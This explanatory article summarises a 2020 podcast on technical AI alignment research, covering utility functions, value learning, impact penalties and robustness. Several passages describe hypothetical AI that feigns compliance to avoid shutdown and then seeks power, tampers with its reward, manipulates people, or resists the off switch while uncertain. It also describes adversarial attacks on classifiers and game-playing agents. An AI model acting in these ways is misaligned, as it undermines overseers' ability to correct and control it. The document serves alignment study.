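# Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris on technical AI alignment in 2018–2019: the April 2020 FLI podcast

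## The episode and the written review behind it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do, or at least try to do, what people want. *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* is a podcast episode about that research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the episode on April 15, 2020. It runs for two hours and 21 minutes. The host, Lucas Perry, takes two researchers, Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, through the field topic by topic and asks which lines of work they expect to succeed. They agree on a good deal, but Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or a loss on that scale) at 5%, while Shlegeris put it at 50%.

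Shah was then in the sixth year of a doctorate in computer science at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Shlegeris was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, an online question session from November 2019, he described a job split about evenly between technical work and recruitment. Most of the technical half was research that MIRI kept private by default, so he could not discuss part of what he knew best on a podcast. He also did not speak for MIRI. When Perry brought up its work on the theory of agency, Shlegeris called himself a bad MIRI employee and said he would not defend it, though he offered some arguments in its favour a few minutes later. Shah has since worked on AI safety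 at Google DeepMind, and Shlegeris has led Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory.

The episode is a sequel to a two-part interview Perry did with Shah alone a year earlier. *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)* covers the field organisation by organisation. In it, Shah described most of CHAI's public work as an attempt to get AI systems to do what we want, and MIRI's as an attempt to become less confused about what intelligence is before anyone tries to direct it. *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019) covers the field approach by approach.

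### How Shah put the review together

Perry based the agenda for the 2020 conversation on Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of public alignment work from 2019, with some from 2018. Shah estimated that he had about 500 articles to choose from, and he linked to more than 300. The survey has a short version of about 1,600 words and a long version of about 8,300. In the long version, Shah tried to state each position in a way its authors would accept, and he put his own opinions in italics. In the short version, he dropped that aim and tried only to convey what people were discussing.

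He named no authors or organisations in the text, suggesting that readers could then judge the arguments by the ideas and not by their trust in whoever wrote them. Readers can still find the names through the links, but the text alone does not show whether several posts in favour of an idea come from several people or from one.

Shah listed the review's gaps himself, and they are large. He barely covered interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), uncertainty estimation or assured autonomy, mainly because he had not been following those fields. He also preferred articles with a conceptual point. If a paper's main result was a better score on some metric, he only linked to it or left it out, because he thought there was little to say about such papers in a yearly review beyond the score. He arranged the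 topics to show connections between articles, so their order doesn't indicate their importance. These choices tilt the review toward argument and away from experiment, and the podcast has the same tilt because it follows the review's outline.

### What the conversation adds, and what it skips

On the podcast, Shah could speak freely about the opinions he had confined to italics in the written review, and Shlegeris could challenge them. Shah began with the traditional argument for AI risk, in which powerful systems behave as expected utility maximisers, agents that always pick the action with the highest average payoff by their own measure. Within a few minutes, Shlegeris complained that Shah was presenting the argument only to refute it, which made the early writers on AI safety sound more wrong than they were. The two ended up agreeing that those writers had probably had sensible reasons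 for worry but had written down weaker ones.

The speakers spend more time on topics they disagree about. According to the timestamps on the Future of Life Institute's page for the episode, robustness takes up 23 minutes, because a discussion of systems that fail in unfamiliar situations turns into an argument about whether companies will bother to make AI safe. Another 21 minutes go to whether anyone should model human preferences as a utility function. Causal models, oracles and decision theory together take up two and a half minutes.

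Shah's outline takes up most of those two and a half minutes. Researchers who use causal models draw a diagram of how the parts of a training set-up affect one another, and use it to find where an AI system would have an incentive to interfere. For example, a system that plans ahead may have an incentive to tamper with its own reward signal. One result is that this incentive goes away if the system judges each plan by its current reward function, not the one it would have afterwards. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its predictions can make themselves true. Someone who hears that they will go to bed at 11 may do so because of the forecast. An oracle could then "choose" among several self-confirming answers, which gives it influence that nobody intended. One proposed fix is a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if its prediction had no effect.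 Perry doubted that anyone would stop at oracles when more active systems are worth more, and Shah agreed that oracles did not look competitive.

Shah declined to discuss decision theory, saying he was not the person to ask. The 2019 interview is a better source. Part 2 includes his long discussion of embedded agency, MIRI's name for the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, separate from the game and able in principle to hold a complete model of it. A person on Earth cannot hold a complete model of the Earth, because the model would have to include that person, and therefore itself.

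The episode also omits the review's discussion of Comprehensive AI Services, which takes up several paragraphs. This is the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of a future in which many specialised services, rather than a single all-purpose agent, do the work of general AI. Perry mentions it in one question, but the answer doesn't address it.

The institute edited the transcript for style and clarity, and Perry inserted two notes with clarifications from Shah. Shah also made two corrections in writing afterwards. He had conflated two definitions when discussing how to measure an AI system's power, and he had made biosecurity sound better managed than he thinks it is. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest he had written since April 2018, covered the episode in issue 96 under the title "Buck and I discuss/argue about AI Alignment". The newest language model named in the conversation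 is GPT-2, and GPT-3 was in the newsletter's headline six issues later.

### What the speakers mean by alignment

Perry asked early on what AI alignment is. Shah answered that people use the word differently and that he usually means intent alignment, meaning that the AI system "is trying to do what you want". A system can be aligned in this sense even if it doesn't know how best to help or makes mistakes.

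Shlegeris expects powerful AI systems to matter a great deal, and he worries that people will not know how to apply them dependably to the problems they care about. He therefore wants ways to build them so that they will "reliably pursue those tasks instead of doing something else" dangerous. He said he was fine with focusing on intent alignment. Like Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose ideas come up throughout the episode, he thinks that if his AI system "incompetently kills everyone", that is a problem for capabilities researchers.

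The two definitions differ on a system that tries hard to help but cannot do so reliably. Shah's definition counts it as aligned, while the one Shlegeris began with does not, at least when its mistakes are dangerous. Both men settled on the narrower notion, which leaves out accidents caused by such mistakes. Shlegeris said later in the episode that he leaves them out because he expects the rest of the world to have to solve ordinary incompetence on its own. Shah argues in the review that humans make mistakes too, so requiring AI systems to withstand every possible mistake sets a standard that no person meets.

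Intent alignment is hard to achieve because developers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it directly. They choose a training objective, which scores the system's performance, and then run gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts the system in small steps to improve its score. Developers can choose the wrong objective, or the system can learn the wrong goal from it. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the goal the trained system pursues matches that objective, in new situations as well as those seen in training.

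Suppose a company trains an assistant to arrange meetings and scores it by the number it books. The assistant fills the calendar with meetings that nobody needs. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the assistant does exactly what the training rewarded and the fault is in the score. The company then switches to a better score, the user's considered opinion of the week's calendar. Every user in training happens to work office hours, and the assistant learns to aim for meetings between nine and five. It scores perfectly until it gets a customer who works nights. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the assistant learned the wrong aim even though the score was right.

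A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Shah writes in the review that, for a sufficiently complex task, the best policy (rule for choosing actions) that gradient descent can find may well be one that does its own optimising. Its goal has to produce good behaviour on the training examples, or gradient descent would not have selected the policy, but away from those examples the goal could lead to almost anything. One plausible goal is influence. A system with this goal would do as people wished at first, since otherwise they would shut it down, and might turn against them once it had gathered enough power. The scheduling assistant's failure, by contrast, shows on the first night shift. Developers cannot rule out mesa-optimisers with bad goals by penalising computation during training, since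 a mesa-optimiser can be both fast and misaligned.

There was little evidence for any of this from existing systems. In the 2019 interview, Shah told Perry that researchers had clarified that inner optimisers could exist, but he was not sure they had done much more. By the time of the review, other researchers had worked the idea out in far more detail, but their work was still an argument about what training would produce. On the podcast, Shah said that people hardly used mesa-optimisers yet. The closest case he knew was meta-learning, in which developers train a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones by itself. Even there, he said, existing systems mostly worked out which familiar task they were facing and ran a policy they had already learned.

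The concept also relied on the word "optimisation", which nobody had defined well. It is hard to define it by mechanism without counting a bottle cap as an optimiser for keeping water in the bottle. Some researchers therefore preferred to drop the word and talk about systems whose capabilities carry over to new situations while their objectives do not. That description fits the scheduling assistant and the influence-seeker equally well, but it loses a useful part of the original definition, which identifies a particular mechanism by which the danger arises.

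### An argument that most of the field accepts

In his question session Shlegeris wondered how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" will think their research direction misguided. Shah nevertheless found one case for safety work on which he saw general agreement within the AI safety community. As he gives it in the review, it has three steps:

1. Nothing requires superhuman agents to treat humans well, just as nothing requires humans to treat gorillas well.
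2. People should have a good technical reason to expect that superhuman agents will treat them well.
3. At present they have no such reason.

The argument does not involve utility functions, so it does not depend on the traditional argument that Shah and Shlegeris had examined closely. It also includes no probability estimate, so someone who puts the probability at 5% can accept it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

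The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is a demand rather than an observation. A critic might accept the other two steps and reply that the reason for confidence need not be technical. Some of the people whose views Shah collected expect early, visible failures that the wider machine learning community will then fix. If they are right, safety could come from ordinary engineering without anyone having a good technical reason for confidence beforehand. The gorilla comparison is also open to objection, because people build AI systems, train them and decide which to release, while gorillas played no such role in making humans. That advantage is real only if the builders know how to use it, which brings the argument back to the third step.

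Shah also describes a talk that raised a different objection. The speaker agreed that advanced AI will be a big deal but doubted that anyone could affect how it turns out so early, just as people could have done little to make the use of electricity safe before it was commonplace. The gorilla argument doesn't address this objection, because it shows that a reason for confidence is missing but not whether research done in 2020 could provide one.

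Both guests treated their forecasts as tentative. As Perry wrapped up, Shlegeris said they could listen to the episode again in a year and "see how dumb we are". Perry liked the idea because the two had given lots of predictions and probabilities, and he thought it would be interesting to see how things stood in a year or two.

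## What utility functions can say about machines and people

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Alignment researchers used these functions mainly to predict how powerful machines would behave, and to describe what people value in a form that a machine could learn and act on. Shah and Shlegeris said on the podcast that the first use had misled them both for a time, and neither expected the second to work for human values as a whole.

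### From a theorem to a power-seeking machine

The older argument starts from a theorem about choices between gambles, such as a coin toss between a holiday and a bicycle. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in the 1940s. The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences obey a few intuitive axioms. One axiom is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If an agent obeys all the axioms, there is a utility function for which it always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

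An agent that breaks the axioms can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again but has lost three pennies.

According to the argument, a powerful AI system will not let anyone drain its resources like this, so it will obey the axioms and therefore be an expected utility maximiser. A maximiser has reason to stay switched on and to gather money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any final goal. Researchers call such aims convergent instrumental subgoals. A machine that pursues them ends up competing with people for control, even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

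Any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility, because the theorem puts no limit on what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be a whole history of the universe. For any rule of behaviour, let U(h, a) be 1 if the rule prescribes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the rule gets the top score at every step, so it maximises U. Shah's example was a robot that only twitches, forever. There is a utility function for which every twitch is the best possible move. If somebody smashes the robot with a hammer, there is another for which breaking at that moment was optimal. Shlegeris used the example of his own walk home. If he takes an inefficient route every day, an observer cannot tell whether he plans badly or likes the route.

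So the twitching robot is an expected utility maximiser, and it has no interest in power. To get from the theorem to danger, one has to say something more about the utility function. Perhaps it is simple, or perhaps it depends only on the state of the world at a given moment and not on the history. Either assumption might be reasonable, but the theorem supports neither. (People's own preferences don't fit the second one well. Whether someone kept a promise is a fact about history, and a snapshot of the world may not show it.)

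Shah later explained the point by describing what the theorem is useful for. An observer could record an agent's choices between N outcomes by listing all N(N−1)/2 pairs, but if the preferences never go in circles, a ranking of the N outcomes is enough. Allowing gambles over those outcomes creates infinitely many options to compare, and the theorem shows that N numbers are still enough to describe the agent's choices. It doesn't determine which outcomes get the high numbers, which is what the worry about AI concerns. In a universe without chance, the theorem would require little more than that preferences not be circular, and hardly anyone would predict human extinction from that.

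Both speakers had once believed the argument. Shah said he wrote an essay against it mainly because he had spent half a year under the "delusion" that it was valid.

### The argument from goals

Even without the theorem, Shlegeris thought the early arguments for AI risk were pretty good overall. Among the published arguments, Shah liked a paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion but thought a well-known introductory talk was misleading. Shlegeris admitted that people like him who read about AI online in 2012 had picked up "a lot of really stupid beliefs", though he didn't blame the best thinkers for that.

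Both men still accepted an argument that doesn't involve the theorem. A route planner such as Google Maps does the one task it was designed for well, but it cannot learn about the world and apply that knowledge to new tasks by itself. Running a company or making policy takes a system that can. Shah said the only known way to build such a system is to give it goals, and a system with goals has the familiar reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. Shlegeris added that even people who want only a very good tool may get an agent, because training searches over a huge number of possible programs and may well find one that is "agent shaped" inside.

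This argument is about what people will build and what training will produce, so evidence can change people's minds about it, as it did Shah's. In a comment on his essay, he wrote that he had come to think deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error on a reward, was more likely to produce general AI than he had once believed. That made him expect powerful systems to be more goal-directed.

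Some readers thought Shah had rejected too much. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's reasoning technically sound but said that it missed an important connection between obeying the axioms and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that there is pressure towards goals, even if the coherence arguments don't prove that a system will have them. In a more recent exchange under Shah's essay, a critic argued that training rewards systems according to later outcomes, so strategies that run around in circles score badly and odd preferences over histories should disappear. Another commenter replied that this argument was fine but was itself the missing premise, since power-seeking follows only once one has shown that a system cares about outcomes. That commenter also thought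 current training supplies the premise, because companies now reward models for verifiably correct results. If so, Shah was right about the logic, but the old conclusion is still fairly plausible.

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, had put one such premise into mathematical form. He assumed that an agent's reward for each state of a small world is drawn at random and that the agent cares a great deal about the distant future. He proved that the best strategies tend to steer towards parts of the future from which the agent can reach more final states. Twitching is still the best strategy for some reward functions, but not for most. Turner admitted that this leaves a gap, because developers do not choose reward functions at random.

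### Why behaviour does not reveal values

If any behaviour fits some utility function, the same problem arises for people. Someone who plans perfectly with utility function U behaves exactly like someone who always makes the worst possible choice with utility function −U, so no observation can tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked this out in general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The behaviour is p(R). An AI system sees only the behaviour and has to work back to R. Now define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair fits every observation as well as the true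 one. Other pairs fit too. Take someone who eats a doughnut every morning:

| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about the doughnut-eater |
|---|---|---|
| R | p, with ordinary human failings | Wants to be healthy, but gives in to temptation |
| −R | −p, the same planner reversed | Wants the opposite, and plans against it |
| Zero everywhere | Behaves the same whatever the reward | Wants nothing and acts out of habit |
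| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Takes the best immediate reward | Wants to do exactly what they do, always |

More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI can predict the person perfectly. Whatever the AI does, there is also some reward function it cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not pick out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program for either of the last two rows needs little beyond a description of the behaviour, so those rows are close to the simplest possible. The program for the reversed pair is only a couple of minus signs longer than the one for the true pair. The program for the true pair is probably long, because it has to include how strong each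 bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to get such details right.

That last step is a conjecture with qualitative support, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* therefore notes that nobody has proved that simplicity fails. But the minus-sign problem is serious on its own, because simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

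Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to the philosopher David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some extra assumption. Shah used the same idea on the podcast. Developers can train a system on facts about what people do, but a utility function specifies how the system should act in new situations, so getting from one to the other requires an assumption. Perry asked whether access to the brain would help. Shah thought not, because facts about neurons are still facts about what is, and somebody would have to assume that a certain neuron firing is good.

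People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The two researchers hope that building a small set of these assumptions into a machine would let it infer the rest.

### What the speakers would do instead

Shah distinguished two projects that were both called value learning. Ambitious value learning means inferring all human values as one utility function and having an AI act on it. He said people would have to settle population ethics, infinite value and much else in moral philosophy to do that before building human-level AI, and he was pessimistic about any plan that required it. Specification learning, a name he made up for the episode, means learning what someone wants in a limited task. For example, a utility function over films is fine for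 recommending films.

Shlegeris was blunter, calling the attempt to model human preferences as a utility function "really dumb and bad". He expected human-level AI systems to be about as good as a person at learning preferences. He thought a music enthusiast with a week to study his Spotify history could probably recommend bands he would like, but he had much less faith that a philosopher could answer hard questions about his preferences after talking to him for a week. Still, he was glad that people worked on the modest version, partly because much of the same engineering would be useful if the ambitious version turned out to be possible. Shah later gave around a 10% chance that it would be okay to approximate people as expected utility maximisers.

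Shlegeris offered two alternatives. The first is to persuade everyone not to use AI for anything that requires understanding large-scale human preferences. The second relies on his expectation that a very capable system will understand people anyway. Even a system whose only goal was to make paperclips would need to understand people to manipulate them into letting it build factories. Developers could then set tasks that the system can do well only by using that understanding, such as answering questions as a person would, which is the idea behind iterated amplification. This way, nobody would have to write down human values. Shah compared this to image recognition, where researchers once designed visual features by hand and then got much better results by letting neural networks find their own.

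The second alternative also has a bridging assumption, roughly that the AI should do what people say they ought to do. Shah thought people might be happy to build that in. Shlegeris liked it as a starting point but gave a case where it goes wrong, in which an AI has to choose a plan for a city. People may not be able to tell from the plans what the city will be like, and their answers may change with the wording of the question. An AI that searches for the plan they respond to most favorably could end up with a bad city. Shlegeris doubted that people would stick to the first alternative or that a full technical solution was feasible.

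A commenter under the transcript was more hopeful than the speakers about inferring values. The commenter accepted that behaviour fits many utility functions but thought this mattered less than the speakers supposed, because there is no true utility function to find. In the commenter's view, talking about goals helps people make rough predictions about each other, and a machine could learn to do this as well as people do. The commenter would judge a machine's attempts at better moral reasoning than ours by the standards people already have for good reasoning, such as careful deliberation and freedom from obvious bias.

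Shah replied that he agreed with all of this and could not see what he or Shlegeris had said against it. He also thought it contained a bridging assumption, which is that people ought to do whatever the best moral reasoner, judged by human standards, says they ought to do. That is an assumption in the same way that "the future will resemble the past" is, and people plan for tomorrow even though they cannot prove that. The commenter admitted misreading the transcript but did not concede that Hume's distinction was a perfect analogy.

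### Would an unsure AI accept correction?

Shah gave one argument for ambitious value learning, though he said it did not convince him. An AI that is unsure what people want might let them correct it, since their wish to change it is evidence that it has got something wrong.

This works in simple cases. Suppose an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, and as far as it knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking without asking has an expected value of +10, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant asks, she will refuse whenever the value is below zero. There is a 60% chance that she approves, and the average value is then +30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The assistant does best by leaving the decision to her. But asking is better only because the assistant is uncertain. If it has already learned that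 the booking is worth +25, asking gains nothing.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends this to shutdown. An AI starts with three candidate utility functions and leans towards the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that the first was wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. Suppose it can find a compromise that scores 40 on either, while the people, who know which is right, would score 60 without it. Given only those two options, it lets them switch it off. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself. If that would score 90, it should resist the off switch while it is still unsure.

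Making the AI believe that it can never learn the answer by watching people would not fix this. The AI deferred to people because it thought their behaviour reflected the right answer. If it cannot learn more, it will maximise the average of the remaining candidate answers, as if it had never been uncertain.

Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that if the true utility function is among the candidates and the AI reads the evidence correctly, then an AI that has learned everything and declines to shut down is doing what people would want. The objection has force when the true function is not among the candidates. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which presents the problem as MIRI's answer to CHAI, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It tries to learn the colour but has no doubt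 that it should make paperclips. To rule out cases like this, designers need a good list of candidates and a correct account of how behaviour reflects values. The second of these is the planner problem again. Uncertainty may make an AI safer while it still has a lot to learn, but designers still have to solve these hard problems.

Shlegeris similarly objected on the podcast that an AI that values whatever its own method of inference leads it to think people want would not let them replace it with an AI that uses a different method. Shah agreed that this holds for an ideal agent over a long period. He was less sure about real systems, because he found it unclear what it would mean for them to value the final output of their own learning process.

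### Penalising impact

Impact regularisation avoids the question of what people value. Designers let the system pursue whatever goal it has and penalise it for large effects on the world. One way to write the penalty is

|E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, noop)]|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action being considered, and noop means doing nothing. V measures how well someone could achieve a goal from then on, and E averages over what might happen. The penalty is how much the action changes what is achievable, compared with doing nothing. The vertical bars make gains count as well as losses, because otherwise a grab for power would look harmless or even good.

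Ideally, V would measure people's ability to get what they want, but that would require knowing their utility function. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, replaces that function with a set of other goals, which can even be random. Suppose there are two goals, and the system could later score 10 on each if it did nothing. If it breaks a vase that the second goal requires, the scores become 10 and 0, an average change of 5. If it seizes a power station, the scores become 60 and 40, an average change of 40. Seizing the power station gets the larger penalty even though nobody told the system that power was bad. Relative reachability, a related method, is based on how many states of the world the system can still reach.

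Shah said that work on penalizing an AI's impact had gone quite a bit further than people expected. He doubted that a system with such a penalty could stop every rival AI project, but he could imagine one that ran a company without trying to take resources from people. Shlegeris expected every version to fail, either because the system would find a way around the definition of impact or because the penalty would make it useless. The existing algorithms also assume that designers can edit the AI's utility function directly, and he did not expect future systems to have one that designers could access. He asked why designers shouldn't just have people rate how "sketchy" each plan looks.

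Shah agreed that a perfect optimiser could get round the penalty, but in practice seizing power seemed to him different enough from everyday activity that a system might learn to tell them apart. He could imagine telling a system, perhaps in plain language, to pursue X without changing its ability to pursue Y or Z. He also conceded that researchers in the area had not thought much about inner alignment, and wondered whether he was more optimistic than Shlegeris or just said things less strongly.

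Turner, replying under the transcript, accepted most of the criticism. He had no good explanation of how the method would scale to general AI or how to get everyone to use low-impact systems. He worked on it because it kept making him less confused. For instance, it had led him to the theorem about random rewards and to surprising experimental results. He thought he might change his research focus after his doctorate. Becoming less confused is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't answer Shlegeris's objection to the method.

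The longest argument was about noop (doing nothing), the term in the formula that looks simplest. Shah had noticed that if impact means a change in how good someone expects their future to be, then nothing can have an impact on a person who foresees everything. This made him doubt the whole approach. Victoria Krakovna, another researcher on impact measures, answered that he should compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, not with the past. Suppose that on a crowded bus one passenger steps on her foot and another steals her wallet. Compared with before the ride, she has a sore foot and no wallet. But she would still have lost the wallet if the first passenger had done nothing, so that passenger's impact is only the sore foot.

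Shah tried the same test on a road. If every other driver suddenly "did nothing", they would all be unconscious at the wheel, causing crashes and a huge traffic jam. By that standard, other drivers have an enormous impact on him just by continuing to drive. He suggested comparing an action with what people expected the agent to do. Krakovna preferred to imagine that the other drivers had never left their garages. Shah replied that the roads would then always be empty, so he would suffer an impact whenever he could not drive at 120 miles an hour. Krakovna pointed out that his standard depends on expectations that may be vague or contradictory. Shah agreed that it was better for predicting what people would call impactful than for preventing a catastrophe. She persuaded him to put less weight on his original doubt, because it was about how people experience what happens to them, while the penalty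 is about what an AI does to others. Neither had a baseline that handled every case, and Krakovna thought it an open question whether one exists.

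## Keeping a system's aims right when people cannot check its work

An impact penalty limits what a system with bad aims can do. Most of the other research that Shah and Shlegeris discussed is meant to give a system good aims and ensure it keeps them, including in situations nobody has tested and on work nobody can check.

### The half of robustness that worried Shlegeris

A robust system does not fail badly when its situation differs slightly from the ones its designers had in mind. Shlegeris sorted such failures into two groups. In the first, the system lacks some capability, such as when it does something terrible while exploring its surroundings. He left these for other people to solve, because he thought simple techniques would probably be enough and did not see how such failures could lead to an existential catastrophe. In the second, failures of inner alignment, a trained system pursues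 the wrong goal. He called inner alignment "half of the AI safety problem or more" and was not very optimistic that ordinary machine learning techniques would solve it.

Shah mostly agreed, but hoped that solutions to the other failures would help with inner alignment too. On reflection, Shlegeris thought so as well. He suggested that researchers who want mesa-optimisers with the right goals should start with image classifiers and adversarial examples. In Shah's example, someone alters a photo of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, but an older classifier labels it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

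One explanation is that classifiers rely on faint patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label, even on new photos. If so, the classifier is doing what its training rewarded, though its designers wanted it to use the features people use. Shah judges in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* that this explanation held up after six critical responses.

### A forecast about image classifiers

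Shah predicted that the problem would "mostly go away" as developers trained bigger networks on more data. Shlegeris expected classifiers that resist small changes to their inputs within "5 or 10 years at the latest", through larger networks, training on adversarial examples and a few other clever ideas. He said he would be very pessimistic about the harder problem of inner alignment if researchers still couldn't build such classifiers after about ten years.

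Researchers measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly when an attack program searches for a small change that fools it. In a common test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, the attack may shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that an ordinary network labels 94.78% of the unaltered photos correctly and 0% under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 98 defended models on the same test. The most robust scored 93.6% on unaltered photos and 75.28% under attack.

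That is a big improvement, but an attacker can still make the best model wrong on about a quarter of the images. On ImageNet, a set of larger and more varied photos, 30 defended models averaged 46.69% accuracy against changes half that size. The average includes models from as far back as 2019, so the best do better. Bunzel also found that the defended models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet photos than the same architectures with standard training. The scores under attack may also be too high, since a stronger attack could succeed where the known ones fail.

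The problem was still unsolved in April 2025, five years after the podcast. Shlegeris's forecast could still come true, because his outer limit is 2030 and he named no target score. Shah gave no date, but there is evidence against his reason for optimism.

Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. They collected many such images and measured how many independent directions they vary in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real cat photos vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, depending on the measure, while the images an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060. These images fill so much of the space of possible images that almost any picture is close to one, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

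The team found the same thing in CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and text. The images that CLIP matched strongly with a phrase varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, whether the phrase was meaningful or gibberish. More data and a different training method had not removed the problem. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, but even the most robust were still far from matching human perception. This correlation does not prove that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust. Like Shlegeris, Salvatore and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a warm-up for alignment.

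### The goalie that falls over

Shah thought tiny changes to pixels were an odd threat to prepare for, because a real attacker would not stick to small changes and probably could not inspect the system's inner workings. For example, a driver cannot add noise to another car's camera image but can drive strangely in front of it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated games between humanoid robots. OpenAI researchers had already trained the players for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which each player practises against earlier versions of its opponent. In a penalty shoot-out, Gleave's team kept the kicker's policy fixed and trained a new goalie against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the goalie only for winning.

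The new goalie never stands up or touches the kicker. It flails on the ground, and according to Shah this confuses the kicker so much that it usually fails even to touch the ball. Against the typical kicker, the new goalie did better than normally trained goalies. The kickers were already unreliable, though, since goalies that moved at random or lay still won as many as 30% to 50% of their games.

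The evidence is clearer in another game, where a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. The team also tested a "masked" runner, which always saw its opponent in a typical starting position, whatever the opponent was doing.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
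| Normally trained | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to exploit the runner | 86% | 1% at most |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse in a normal game but is almost completely protected from the exploiting blocker. This blocker therefore wins almost entirely through what the runner sees, rather than by getting in its way.

The team then trained the runner further, with half its games against the exploiting blocker and half against a normal one. The runner learned to beat the exploiting blocker, but when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that could defeat it. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, was somewhat encouraged that the new blocker had to trip the runner up instead of just flailing. He recommended that developers of safety-critical systems test them with such attacks before relying on them, because the victims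 had done well against every ordinary opponent and a person watching would not have thought the flailing robots dangerous.

### Competent behaviour with the wrong aim

The confused kicker stops being able to play rather than pursuing a different goal, so by Shlegeris's division this is a failure of capability. Shah later gave an example of a failure of aim in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021). It came from an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character jumps over enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on many levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and stayed there.

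By then Shah was defining inner alignment by how a system behaves. By his definition, it fails when circumstances change and the system competently does something its designers did not want, whether or not it contains a mesa-optimiser. Researchers can therefore test for this failure without knowing how to recognise optimisation inside a network.

Shah also imagined an assistant that has learned to schedule meetings by email. When people start using emoji polls instead, the assistant knows how the polls work, but it replies that it doesn't understand them and asks to schedule by email, because messages like that lead to a meeting arranged by email. Shah did not know whether a real system would do this, but he did not think anyone could rule it out.

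It can be hard to say whether such a failure is one of inner or outer alignment. Shah first looks at the feedback the system got in training. If some of it was wrong, outer alignment failed. If it was all correct, he asks what feedback the designers would have given in the new situation. That question has a definite answer when the reward is written as a program, but often not when the feedback comes from people.

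Shah thought that machine learning researchers would probably have predicted the CoinRun result, since "always go right" is much easier for a network to learn than recognising a yellow coin from pixels. He therefore did not think it showed that systems pick up arbitrary goals. The experiment does show that correct rewards in training can fail to determine which aim a system learns. It is weak evidence for the more frightening idea that a system could learn a goal nobody would have guessed.

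MIRI hoped that people who understood optimisation well enough could build an optimiser directly and choose its goal, instead of searching through huge numbers of programs and risking finding a mesa-optimiser. Shlegeris could not see how MIRI's work on agency would lead to a good alignment strategy. Shah doubted that anyone would understand optimisation soon enough to build systems able to rival those from ordinary training.

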